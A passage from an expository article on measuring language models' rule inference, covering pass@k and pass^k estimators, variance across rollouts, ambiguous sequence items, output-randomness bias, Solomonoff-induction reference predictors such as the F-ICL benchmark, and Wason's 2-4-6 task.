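C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n rollouts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 3 of 10 rollouts are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the true value on average, because any k of the n rollouts are a fair sample of k rollouts. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 51% here and is too low on average. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), which gives 3/45, or 7%, here.

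### Two models with the same average

Imagine a test with 100 items and ten rollouts per item. Model A solves 50 of the items in every rollout and never solves the other 50. Model B has an even chance of solving any item in any rollout. Their expected scores are:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| avg@10 | 50% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 50% to 99% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |

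B fails an item ten times in a row with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, which gives the 99.9%. The accuracy of its majority vote depends on how often its wrong answers agree. If it always gives the same wrong number for an item, the vote is right half the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the correct answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens for about 99% of items.

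A seems to have inferred (or remembered) half of the rules. B is harder to interpret. It might find every rule but make an arithmetic mistake half the time. Or it might narrow each item to two plausible continuations and pick one at random, without settling on a rule. All of these behaviours give an avg@10 of 50%, and pass@10 makes B look almost perfect even if it is picking at random between two continuations.

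### A thousand answers to a hundred items

The two models also differ in how much their scores say about new items. A tester who treats the 1,000 rollouts as independent gets a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points, for both models. This is right for B, but A gives ten identical results on each item, so nine of every ten rollouts add nothing. A's results are really 100 observations, and their standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The 95% interval for its score on new items of the same kind is therefore about 40% to 60%, not 47% to 53%.

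Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that covers both cases. They use a hierarchical model, in which each item has its own success rate and each rollout is a random draw at that rate. With m items and n rollouts per item, the variance of the average score is

σ²/m + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(mn)

where μ is the mean success rate and σ² is the variance of the success rates between items. The first part comes from the choice of items, and the second from the randomness of the rollouts. For A, σ² is 0.25 and the second part is zero. For B, σ² is zero and only the second part remains. More rollouts shrink only the second part.

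Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the rollouts for each item, then calculating the standard error from those averages. This simple method is right for both models. He also calculates that if the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two rollouts per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. A tester who needs more precision than that has to write more items.

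The items may not be independent either. Suppose that the 100 items are 20 rules, each used with five different starting numbers, and that A solves either all five versions of a rule or none. The standard error is then √(0.25/20), or 11 points. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

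Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce this noise. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 is always right at temperature 0, while one that gives it 0.49 is always wrong. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to 0 or 1 triples the variance between items, which extra rollouts can't reduce. Miller suggests using the model's token probabilities directly where possible, since they give the same information as an unlimited number of rollouts. This works only when the model answers without written reasoning.

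### Items with two correct answers

Unlike the earlier items, which each had one correct answer, the sequence 7, 11, 15 has two defensible continuations if the solver may use bitwise "or". This operation, written |, takes two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has a 1. The terms fit 4x + 3 for x = 1, 2, 3, which gives 19 next. They also fit (3x)|3 for x = 2, 3, 4. For x = 4, this combines 12 (1100) with 3 (0011) to give 15 (1111). For x = 5, it combines 15 with 3, so the next term is 15 again.

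Three models could treat this item in different ways:

| Answers in ten rollouts | Score if the key is 19 | Score if the key is 15 | Mean of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 every time | 100% | 0% | 19 |
| 15 every time | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| 19 five times, 15 five times | 50% | 50% | 17 |

All thirty answers follow from a rule that fits the shown terms. The 50% scores of B and the third model look alike, but none of the third model's answers is a mistake. Averaging the numbers themselves is even worse, because it gives 17, which fits neither rule and which the model never answered. Majority vote avoids this, but it reduces a six-to-four split to a single answer and hides the four that followed the other rule.

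The example comes from Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. Most people would never think of the second rule, but the prompt listed eight types of function, including the one with bitwise "or", so both rules were fair candidates. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to continue ambiguous sequences and, in a separate conversation, to write the function behind each sequence. A pair of answers counted as consistent if the function produced both the shown terms and the model's continuation.

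| Model | Consistent pairs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

The last column assumes that a model picks at random among the valid answers each time. This baseline is easy to beat, because a model that favors 4x + 3 over (3x)|3 will choose it in both conversations, even if nothing else makes its answers consistent. The researchers also told the models to choose at random when several rules fitted, and this made little difference. But they used temperature 0, which removes the usual source of randomness, so the instruction was unlikely to have much effect.

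They then examined how text-davinci-003 spread its probability over possible continuations. It almost always ranked the other correct continuations above every wrong one, which is good evidence that it had computed more than one. They conclude that models usually "place significant weight on alternative, inconsistent answers", but the median log probability of a correct answer that the model didn't choose was only about −13.8, compared with −20.7 for a wrong answer. If these are natural logarithms, the typical alternative had a chance of about one in a million, and a tester would practically never see it in a sample. Some alternatives must have been much more likely, but the figures don't support the idea that sampling would often produce them.

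These models are now only of historical interest. A later test, *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses problems for which a computer can list every explanation that fits the evidence. In one task, the model sees which parts of a network respond when another part is disturbed, and has to propose diagrams of what influences what. In another, it sees a structure of blocks from above and has to propose what the structure might be. The model gets as many tries as there are valid explanations. *HypoSpace* reports the share of the model's proposals that fit the evidence (validity) and the share of all valid explanations that it finds (recovery).

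| Model | Validity, both tasks | Recovery, 160 diagrams | Recovery, 125 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 58% | 79% |

Averaging validity over these tries would give a perfect score, even though each model missed between a fifth and two fifths of the explanations. The researchers attribute the misses to mode collapse, a tendency to repeat a few answers.

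That is fair only if the model could see its earlier proposals. If it had drawn 160 times from the 160 diagrams, independently and with equal probability, it would have found only about 63% of them because some draws would repeat. GPT-5's 71% would then be better than ideal sampling. The paper describes the draws as independent, but in its formulas each proposal also depends on the earlier ones. The results support the formulas, since GPT-5 found 98.8% of the structures when there were 27 of them, and independent draws would find about 64%. So the models could apparently see what they had already proposed and still repeated themselves on the larger sets, which counts against them.

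Chen and colleagues tripled the number of tries on the hardest version of a third task, about genetic interactions. Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 9.9. Extra tries can't undo earlier discoveries, so the falls must come from differences between runs or problems. Still, the extra tries should have produced a clear gain if the models had been exploring widely.

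If a model gives a second valid continuation of a number sequence 1% of the time, ten rollouts have only about a 10% chance of including it. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence that the model considered only one rule.

### Many tries and a checker

When a model answers with programs and a computer checks each one, pass@k measures the model and the checker together. A model that infers the rule needs only one try, but one that writes many loosely related programs may also succeed, because the checker picks out the correct one. In the extreme case, a procedure that lists all programs from the shortest upwards will eventually write a correct one without using the terms of the sequence.

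Pass@k can still be useful. Scientists also propose hypotheses and test them, as does the hypothesis search in the section on programs. But what pass@k measures depends on which terms the checker uses. If it uses only the shown terms, anyone with the same data could make the same selection. If it uses the held-out terms, pass@k also counts a correct program that nobody could have picked out without already knowing the answer.

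With next-term prediction, the problem is guessing. If the next terms in a test are all whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program that ignores the sequence and answers 1, 2, 3 and so on has a pass@100 of 100%. Yona and colleagues looked for this effect on 128 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Their baseline gives the same answers to every problem, in order of how often they occur in the training problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the results for Llama 3 70B were:

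| Source of the 1,000 answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% |
| 10 samples from the model, then 990 common answers | 91% |
| 1,000 common answers, no model | 73% |

They suggest measuring how much of the baseline's shortfall a model makes up:

(model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Llama this is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%, so it clearly did more than guess. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and that models either know the answer or can do little better than guess. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because ten samples plus guesses left 9% of the problems unsolved, while 1,000 samples left only 3%.

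Among weaker models, every Pythia model did worse than the list of common answers. Earlier research had found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, but the baseline suggests that this increase may reflect lucky guesses rather than hidden ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one of those nine, on a problem about two cyclists, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which doesn't follow but happened to be the right answer.

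A list of common numbers would be too weak a baseline for number sequences, where the answers vary more. A better baseline would apply a few stock methods to every item, such as repeating the last difference, repeating the last ratio and extending the table of differences. For 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, these give 45, 60 and 247, all wrong, but a fourth method, repeating the difference before last, gives the correct answer, 31. A model's pass@4 should be clearly higher than the combined score of these four methods before a tester credits it with finding rules.

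### Whether the spread of answers shows uncertainty

The share of rollouts with each answer is not a reliable measure of the model's degree of belief. If a model answers 19 in seven rollouts and 15 in three, it may not consider the rule that gives 19 a little over twice as likely as the one that gives 15. The shares would reflect its beliefs only if it gave answers in proportion to them, and models are bad at matching frequencies even when the prompt states them.

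*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) found early evidence of the problem in Meta's first LLaMA models. The models mostly gave the right kind of answer but with the wrong frequencies, and the version trained to follow instructions did worse.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers. The prompt said to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and one of the other three almost never. An attacker who noticed this would succeed in 99.9% of attacks, compared with 75% against a random guard. The models' written reasoning about such tasks showed that they understood the distribution they were meant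 to follow. They could also convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a suitable choice, so they lacked their own source of randomness.

Much of the bias seems to come from the training done after a model has learned to predict text. When Gu and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B Think for a random digit, it gave 3 a probability of 69%. The base version, which hadn't had this later training, gave no digit more than 14%.

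Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the same effect without sampling. For each whole number in a range, he calculated the probability that the model writes exactly that number and then stops. (Without the stop, the probability of 1 would include that of 17, which begins with the same digit.) He then calculated how much of the probability would have to move to make the numbers equally likely. In all 15 pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions had less even probabilities than its base version. For Gemma 3 4B and the numbers 1 to 30, the share that would have to move rose from 13.5% to 96.6%, and in one setting the trained version gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling, a common practice, added only about 3.5 points to the typical model's share, so most of the concentration is in the model's own probabilities.

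This is strong evidence that later training narrows a model's answers even when there is no rule to find. It is only indirect evidence about sequence tests, because choosing a random number is a different task from continuing 7, 11, 15. Still, a model that answers 19 in every rollout may not be certain that the rule is 4x + 3, and one version of a model may have a higher pass@k than another only because its answers vary more.

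### Right once and right every time

A user who relies on a model without checking its answers needs it to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test for this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers every question four times. Under the strictest score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries.

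The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. On the strictest score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some cheaper models did far worse on the strictest score. The lowest scored 18.6%, but it still solved more than 98% of families when one success in four was enough.

The score drops from about 97% to 86% because a family counts only if all 16 answers are right. A model that made mistakes at random in 3% of its answers would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). A model that always failed on the same 3% of families, and only on those, would have a strict score of 97%. The best models' 86% lies between the two, so their mistakes cluster in certain families but are not completely predictable. Neither the single-try accuracy nor the strict score shows this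 alone.

The exam probably overstates how unreliable these models are on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the remaining mistakes involved pictures. The exam's design would still transfer well to number sequences. A family could apply one rule, such as adding one and doubling, to four starting numbers, such as 2, 5, 11 and 20. A model that has found the rule should continue all four sequences, and a lucky guess on one would no longer earn credit.

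### The case for averaging, and what to add to it

For many purposes, avg@n is the right summary. It estimates the chance that a single answer is correct, which is what matters to someone who asks once and uses the answer. Averaging also removes a lot of noise for a model like B. On 100 items, its score from one rollout per item would fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. With ten rollouts per item, that range is 47% to 53%.

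Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that averages also rank models more reliably than pass@k. They tested 11 models on problems from four mathematics competitions, with 80 rollouts per problem, and measured how many rollouts each method needed before its ranking settled. On one competition the average needed about 44 rollouts and pass@k about 70, and on another they needed 27 and 49. On the other two, pass@k often failed to settle on the reference ranking.

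However, their reference ranking was based on the average over all 80 rollouts. pass@k measures something else, as A and B show, so it may not reach that ranking no matter how many rollouts there are. The comparison supports using averages to estimate average performance, but it doesn't show that pass@k is a poor measure of whether a model can find an answer within k tries.

An average is much more useful alongside the results for each item. With ten rollouts, a chart of A's results has 50 items with no successes and 50 with ten. B's chart has a single hump, with about 66 items having four to six successes. Zhang and colleagues drew such charts for four models, using 50 rollouts per item. On the harder tests, the success rates were spread widely between 0 and 1, so these models were often more like B than A. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more items had success rates close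 to 0 or 1.

They also used the individual results to look for faulty items. If a model rarely gives the expected answer but its rollouts mostly agree with each other, the answer key may be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B showed this pattern on 18 GSM8K problems. The researchers checked them by hand and found eight mislabelled or ambiguous. The same check would flag the second model in the 7, 11, 15 example, which answers 15 every time when the key is 19, but not the third, whose answers are split.

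In another of their results, the best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K differed by 18.6 points. That gap is too large to come from the randomness of a single rollout, which is their explanation. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and under their own model, 50 runs should differ by at most about 4 points. Something must have affected many problems in the same run, such as a technical fault. Averaging over runs would have hidden such a fault, but a table of results by run makes it obvious.

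Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate for each item. They start by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After c successes in n rollouts, the estimated rate is

(c + 1)/(n + 2)

so ten successes in ten rollouts give 11/12, or 92%, rather than 100%. This is sensible for a single item, since ten successes don't prove that an eleventh will follow. The average of these estimates ranks models in exactly the same order as avg@n, but it comes with an interval that is valid even for few rollouts. The researchers advise against declaring a winner when the intervals of two models overlap.

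Such an interval describes only the items in the test. For A, the method gives a standard deviation of 0.8 points, although A's score on 100 new items could easily be 5 points higher or lower. The method's starting assumption also fits A poorly, because all of A's success rates are 0 or 1. A hierarchical model can estimate this pattern from the other items and adjust its estimates to match, so it is the better choice for a test with many items and few rollouts.

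This Bayesian method can sort answers into more than two categories. For the sequence 7, 11, 15, a tester could count answers of 19, answers of 15, other numbers and missing answers separately, then decide how much credit each deserves. The third model would get full marks if the tester accepted both rules, and anyone who disagreed could apply their own weights to the same counts. The tester already has these counts after sampling the rollouts, so publishing them takes almost no extra work. Readers can then use them to calculate avg@n, majority vote, pass@k and pass^k.

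## Comparing a model's probabilities with an ideal predictor

Some researchers use a reference predictor to decide how often a model should continue 7, 11, 15 with 19 and how often with 15, since an answer key only marks each answer right or wrong. They state a prior, calculate how probable each answer is given the shown terms, and compare those probabilities with the model's. A model does well if it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants under that prior.

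### Solomonoff induction

The best-known ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It has three steps:

1. Give every program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ.
2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the shown terms.
3. Give each possible next term a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight.

Suppose only two programs fit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the one for doubling is two bits shorter than the one for the regions of a circle. Doubling then has four times the weight, so 32 gets a probability of 0.8 and 31 gets 0.2. Infinitely many programs actually fit, but the long, contrived ones have very little weight. No computer can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually print another term or run forever.

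### Log loss and divergence

Log loss scores a prediction once the next term is known. If the predictor gave that term a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q, whatever comes next. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the possible outcomes. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Here are two invented models compared with the reference for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:

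| Predictor | Probability of 32 | Probability of 31 | Expected log loss | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Confident model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.083 |
| Hesitant model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.052 |

The expected loss is accurate only if the reference's probabilities are right. The confident model has the highest expected loss because it loses 6.6 bits whenever the next term is 31.

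Solomonoff induction has a limit on its total log loss for any sequence that a program generates. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, because that program fits every term. This probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to the individual terms, so its losses add up to at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Whenever its most probable answer is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least one bit. The predictor can therefore make at most 20 such mistakes.

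*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models can generalise because they approximate this ideal. Testing the claim requires a reference that a computer can calculate.

### A machine with five instructions

Ozelim and Zenil calculated one for F-ICL, the benchmark they released in August 2026 after their work on SuperARC. (ICL stands for in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt.) Their machine, F, works on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and has only five instructions:

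| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | Move one cell left |
| `>` | Move one cell right |
| `+` | Flip the digit in the current cell |
| `[` | If the current digit is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current digit is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

The input occupies some of the cells, and the rest start at 0. The output is the digits in all the cells the program visited. For example, `>+<` moves right, flips a digit and moves back, so it turns 10 into 11.

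The researchers ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, with a limit of 1,024 steps each. A program of L instructions takes (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, because the code has six symbols (the five instructions and a stop sign). One instruction takes 6 bits and thirteen take 37. For a new input x and a set of examples E, the probability of an output s is

P(s | x, E) = (weight of programs that fit E and turn x into s) / (weight of programs that fit E)

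Their paper works through a small case with programs of up to three instructions, where the task is to predict what a hidden program outputs when its input is empty. Before any examples, the output 00 has a probability of 0.186, and programs that never stop account for 0.565. One example, in which the input 0 gives 00, rules out every program that would give another answer, so the probability of 00 rises to 1.

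F produces more zeros than ones because the cells start at 0. The researchers corrected this by pairing each program with a copy that swaps the two digits, and they also included a swapped version of every task.

### The tasks and the score

In the 120 induction tasks, the model gets up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and has to predict the program's output on another input. In the 300 continuation tasks, it gets an input and the first digits of the output, and has to predict whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end of the output. Where possible, the researchers read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many rollouts.

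For each type of task, they average the divergence between the model and the reference over all the predictions. Call this average D. They also calculate it for the worst possible predictor (W) and for a keystroke predictor that gives 0, 1 and the end a probability of one third each (U). The score is then

- ½ + ½ (U − D)/U if D is at most U
- ½ (W − D)/(W − U) if D is larger than U

The worst predictor therefore scores 0, the keystroke predictor ½ and the reference 1. If U is 0.2 bits and W is 0.8, a model with a D of 0.1 scores 0.75 and one with a D of 0.5 scores 0.25. The final score is the average of the scores on the two types of task.

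### Right answers, different probabilities

Models answered up to 92% of the induction queries correctly after eight examples. But of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 were farther from the reference than the keystroke predictor was.

| Predictor | Correct after eight examples | F-ICL score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 1 |
| Fixed table of the reference's average probabilities | – | 0.60 |
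| gpt-oss-20b, run locally | 32% | 0.51 |
| Keystroke predictor | – | 0.50 |
| Counts of digits and pairs in the prompt | – | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 86% | 0.33 |

The model with the best score was right only about a third of the time, and score and accuracy had no clear relationship across models. The score therefore doesn't measure a model's ability to give the right answer.

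The reference was right on 98% of tasks after four examples, while the average model reached only 62% after eight. With one example, 69 of the 81 runs were farther from the reference than with none. This may be because the models often copied an output from the prompt. Such copies made up 41% of their wrong answers, rising to 70% after eight examples. Only 2.8% of the wrong answers matched the reference's most probable answer, so the models rarely erred by preferring a simpler rule to the true one.

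The swapped tasks give some evidence that doesn't depend on F's exact weights. If every 0 and 1 in the prompt is swapped, a solver that treats the two digits alike would swap every digit of its answer too. The median model did so on only 52% of tasks. That suggests that models are sensitive to surface details, although treating the digits differently is reasonable if 0010 represents the number two.

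### Losing a task already solved

More examples sometimes made a model give up a correct answer. Even an ideal predictor can do this. Suppose three programs fit the examples so far. The true program has a probability of 0.2 and the second has 0.5, and both predict output A. The third has 0.3 and predicts output B. Output A therefore has a probability of 0.7, and B has 0.3. If the next example rules out the second program, the true program rises to 0.4 and the third to 0.6, so B becomes more probable than A until a later example rules out the third program.

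The reference lost a correct answer 46 times and gained one 406 times, or about one loss for every nine gains. All its losses came at the first or second example, and it recovered every lost answer by the end. Across 98 complete runs, the models had 6,545 losses and 13,702 gains, or about one loss for every two gains. In 24% of the cases where a model had solved a task at some point, its answer after eight examples was wrong.

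The comparison is rough because the reference's figures come from a set of 480 tasks and the models' from a set of 120. Some losses may also be noise, since Claude Fable 5 repeated only 86% of its answers when the researchers sent it identical prompts. But noise can't easily explain all the losses, because the researchers ran more than half of the configurations on their own computers at temperature 0. The result is decent evidence that models often drop a rule that still fits, though a predictor with a different prior could also switch rules more often than F does.

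### What the distance can't show

The prompt describes the source of the outputs only as a fixed program. It leaves out F, the limit of 13 instructions and the preference for short programs. If a model's prior favored programs that look like Python, different rules would count as simple, so its probabilities would differ from the reference's even if it updated them perfectly.

Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the gap "cannot be read as irrationality" because it combines the model's updating with its default prior. They didn't test a prompt that describes the machine, though they call this a necessary control. Describing the machine could make a large difference, as it did when GPT-5 was told that a three-state machine had produced its strings. They propose comparing the current prompt with one that discloses the machine, prior and limits, and with another that also explains how they selected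 the tasks.

That selection matters because the continuation tasks have equal numbers of outputs for each length from three to eight digits, while F's prior favours shorter ones, so the reference isn't the best predictor of the actual outputs. It lost an average of 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the keystroke predictor, and 39 of the 80 runs with a full score predicted the outputs better than the reference did. A score below ½ therefore doesn't mean a model predicted worse than random keystrokes.

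On these tasks, 89% of the distance comes from predicting when the output ends. After two digits, the reference gives an average probability of 0.82 that the output ends, although no output in the test is that short. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of the 80 runs were still farther from the reference than the keystroke predictor, so the main result holds. But the ranking of models changed almost completely, which undermines the finding that OpenAI's models have moved away from the reference since 2024.

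The scores also provide little evidence about models that reason before answering. The researchers had to turn reasoning off or severely limit it for the leading commercial models, because the providers release probabilities only in those modes. In July 2026, only one of the four leading laboratories they checked, OpenAI, still released probabilities for its newest models.

The prompt's format also affects the result. A full stop marks the end of an output, and replacing it with an x changed the average divergence by up to 0.24 bits in four of the five models tested. A model can also improve its score by failing to follow the format. If it gives none of the three expected symbols a measurable probability, the software assigns each of them one third, which is closer to the reference than the model's real answers were.

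### Testing every prior at once

Perhaps the models reason well from some other prior. Ozelim and Zenil tried to test this without specifying the prior, using the same argument as in the 20-bit example. If a predictor averages over programs and gives the true one weight w, its total loss on a sequence can't exceed −log₂ w bits. The model's total loss on the output was over 10 bits in 86.7% of 23,998 cases and over 20 bits in 39.3%. To explain a loss over 10 bits, a prior would have to give the true program a weight below about one in a thousand, and for a loss over 20 bits, below about one in a million.

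Such weights are not unusual for this task. The keystroke predictor also loses more than 10 bits on every output of six or more digits, and the reference loses about 17 bits on an average output (2.65 bits for each of 6.5 symbols, counting the end symbol). A loss of 10 or 20 bits is therefore weak evidence against an alternative prior.

A second bound applies to a model's extra loss over the reference, which can't exceed −log₂ w bits if the model's prior includes F's prior with weight w. The extra loss exceeded 10 bits in 29.6% of cases, which is possible only if w is below 1/1024. But there is little reason to expect a model that hasn't encountered F to give F's prior a weight of even one in a thousand.

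These bounds could rule out a fixed prior only if the total kept growing as the sequences got longer. Every output here ends by the ninth symbol, and when the researchers left out predictions about the end, the losses were already shrinking. They acknowledge that such short sequences can't exclude a prior that gives the truth very little weight. The mathematics is sound, but settling the question would take much longer sequences.

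### Two earlier experiments

Much older models did quite well in a test that avoided the selection problem. Wyeth (2025), in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, generated 10,000 binary sequences by running random programs, which roughly follows Solomonoff's prior. GPT-2 models from 2019 predicted these sequences better than k-Markov models, which predict each digit from the k digits before it, even though the k-Markov models had been trained on 10,000 other sequences from the same source. A Transformer trained on such sequences did best, though not by much.

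Larger GPT-2 models did slightly better than smaller ones on long sequences, but were not consistently better overall. Wyeth could calculate only a loose bound on the ideal predictor's loss, so the experiment shows that GPT-2 used more than short patterns but not how close it came to the ideal. The project lasted one week, and Wyeth leaves open whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

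Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models repeating patterns of coin flips, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced the flips. After a few flips the models assigned a high probability to the random process, but at some point they switched abruptly to assigning a high probability to the algorithm. The researchers see this as a sign that the models select one hypothesis at a time, because averaging over hypotheses should change the answer gradually.

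But averaging can also produce a fast switch. A fair coin produces any particular series of n flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If a repeating pattern starts with a weight of 2⁻¹² relative to the coin, the odds in its favour are 2ⁿ⁻¹² after n matching flips. The pattern's probability is then 0.2 after 10 flips and 0.8 after 14, so the abrupt switch is weak evidence for selection. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model used in the second by January 2024.

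### Training models to match a reference

F-ICL hasn't yet shown that a predictor can score high without access to the reference. The fixed table that scored 0.60 used the reference's probabilities, and simple counts from the prompt scored below 0.5. Ozelim and Zenil suggest training a network on samples from a universal prior to see whether it scores higher.

*Learning to Learn a Language* gives some reason to expect this to work. Every training sequence for its network came from a new random system, so achieving the lowest possible loss required averaging over the systems that could have produced the terms so far. The network then predicted a sequence that marks each whole number as prime or not. After a million terms, its loss was 0.28 bits per term, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the declining density of primes, so it must have learned some other regularity, perhaps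 that even numbers above 2 are never prime.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, to reproduce calculated probabilities. To create the training data, a language model generated situations, such as a tournament with a few known results, and questions about them, such as how strong a player is. For each situation, it also wrote a probabilistic program, which describes how hidden quantities like strength lead to results and allows for chance. Running the program gave a probability for each answer from 0 to 100. The full dataset had 14,912 situations and 59,633 questions.

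The trained models were tested on patterns of results absent from the training data. On sports questions, Llama's agreement with people's average answers (R²) rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with training, about the same as the 0.77 for probabilistic programs from earlier research. Training only on sports also brought Llama's answers to healthcare questions closer to those the programs calculated.

The training also brought Llama's confidence closer to its accuracy on unrelated tests. On MMLU, the average gap between the two fell from 28 percentage points to 11, while accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Training on just the average of each distribution reduced the gap only to 22 points. The full probabilities therefore gave the model useful information that a single right answer would have left out.

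Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model than Llama, were farther from the programs' answers than Llama's were before training. They take this as a sign that strong models answer such questions poorly. As with F-ICL, though, the prompt describes the situation but not the program's assumptions, which came from another language model. Gemini's answers may reflect different but equally reasonable assumptions about how much a player's strength varies or how often the weaker side wins. The programs' agreement with people supports their assumptions for sports, but the researchers didn't make the same comparison for healthcare.

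## Letting the model choose its own test cases

A model that sees only 7, 11, 15 can't tell whether the tester has 4x + 3 or (3x)|3 in mind, and a reference predictor can only calculate how much weight to give each rule. A model that can request the next term can tell the two rules apart. CodeARC allows this by letting models query a hidden function. In most tests of this type, though, each query gives the model less information, because the model proposes a case and finds out only whether it fits a hidden rule. This design goes back to the psychologist Peter Wason.

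### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it:

1. The student wrote down three more numbers and the reason for choosing them.
2. Wason said whether the numbers fitted the rule.
3. The student repeated this until highly confident, then announced a rule.
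4. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so, and the student could carry on for up to 45 minutes in all.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right at their first announcement. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four triples fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. Any triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so she could never have heard a "no" by testing more of them. She needed to try a triple that broke her own rule. Learning that 2, 4, 7 fitted, for example, would have refuted her guess.

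The students who were wrong at first had tried 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. Wason blamed the students' failure to look for evidence against their guesses. He also considered whether they might have assumed that 2, 4, 6 could fit only one rule because they knew number-series puzzles, in which only one continuation counts as right.

The task therefore measures how well a model chooses tests and decides when to stop, as well as how well it infers a rule from examples. Wason had students keep a written record so that they didn't have to rely on memory, but a language model has to keep track of its earlier tests over a long conversation.

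### When a confirming test can refute a guess

Psychologists often describe the students' mistake as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this mixes up two things. A positive test is a case that should fit the rule if the guess is right, and a negative test is one that should not. Either can refute a guess, depending on how the guess and the rule overlap. In this table, the guess is always "increasing by two":

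| True rule | The guess is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 6, 8, 10 fits, as every positive test will | 2, 4, 7 fits, which refutes the guess |
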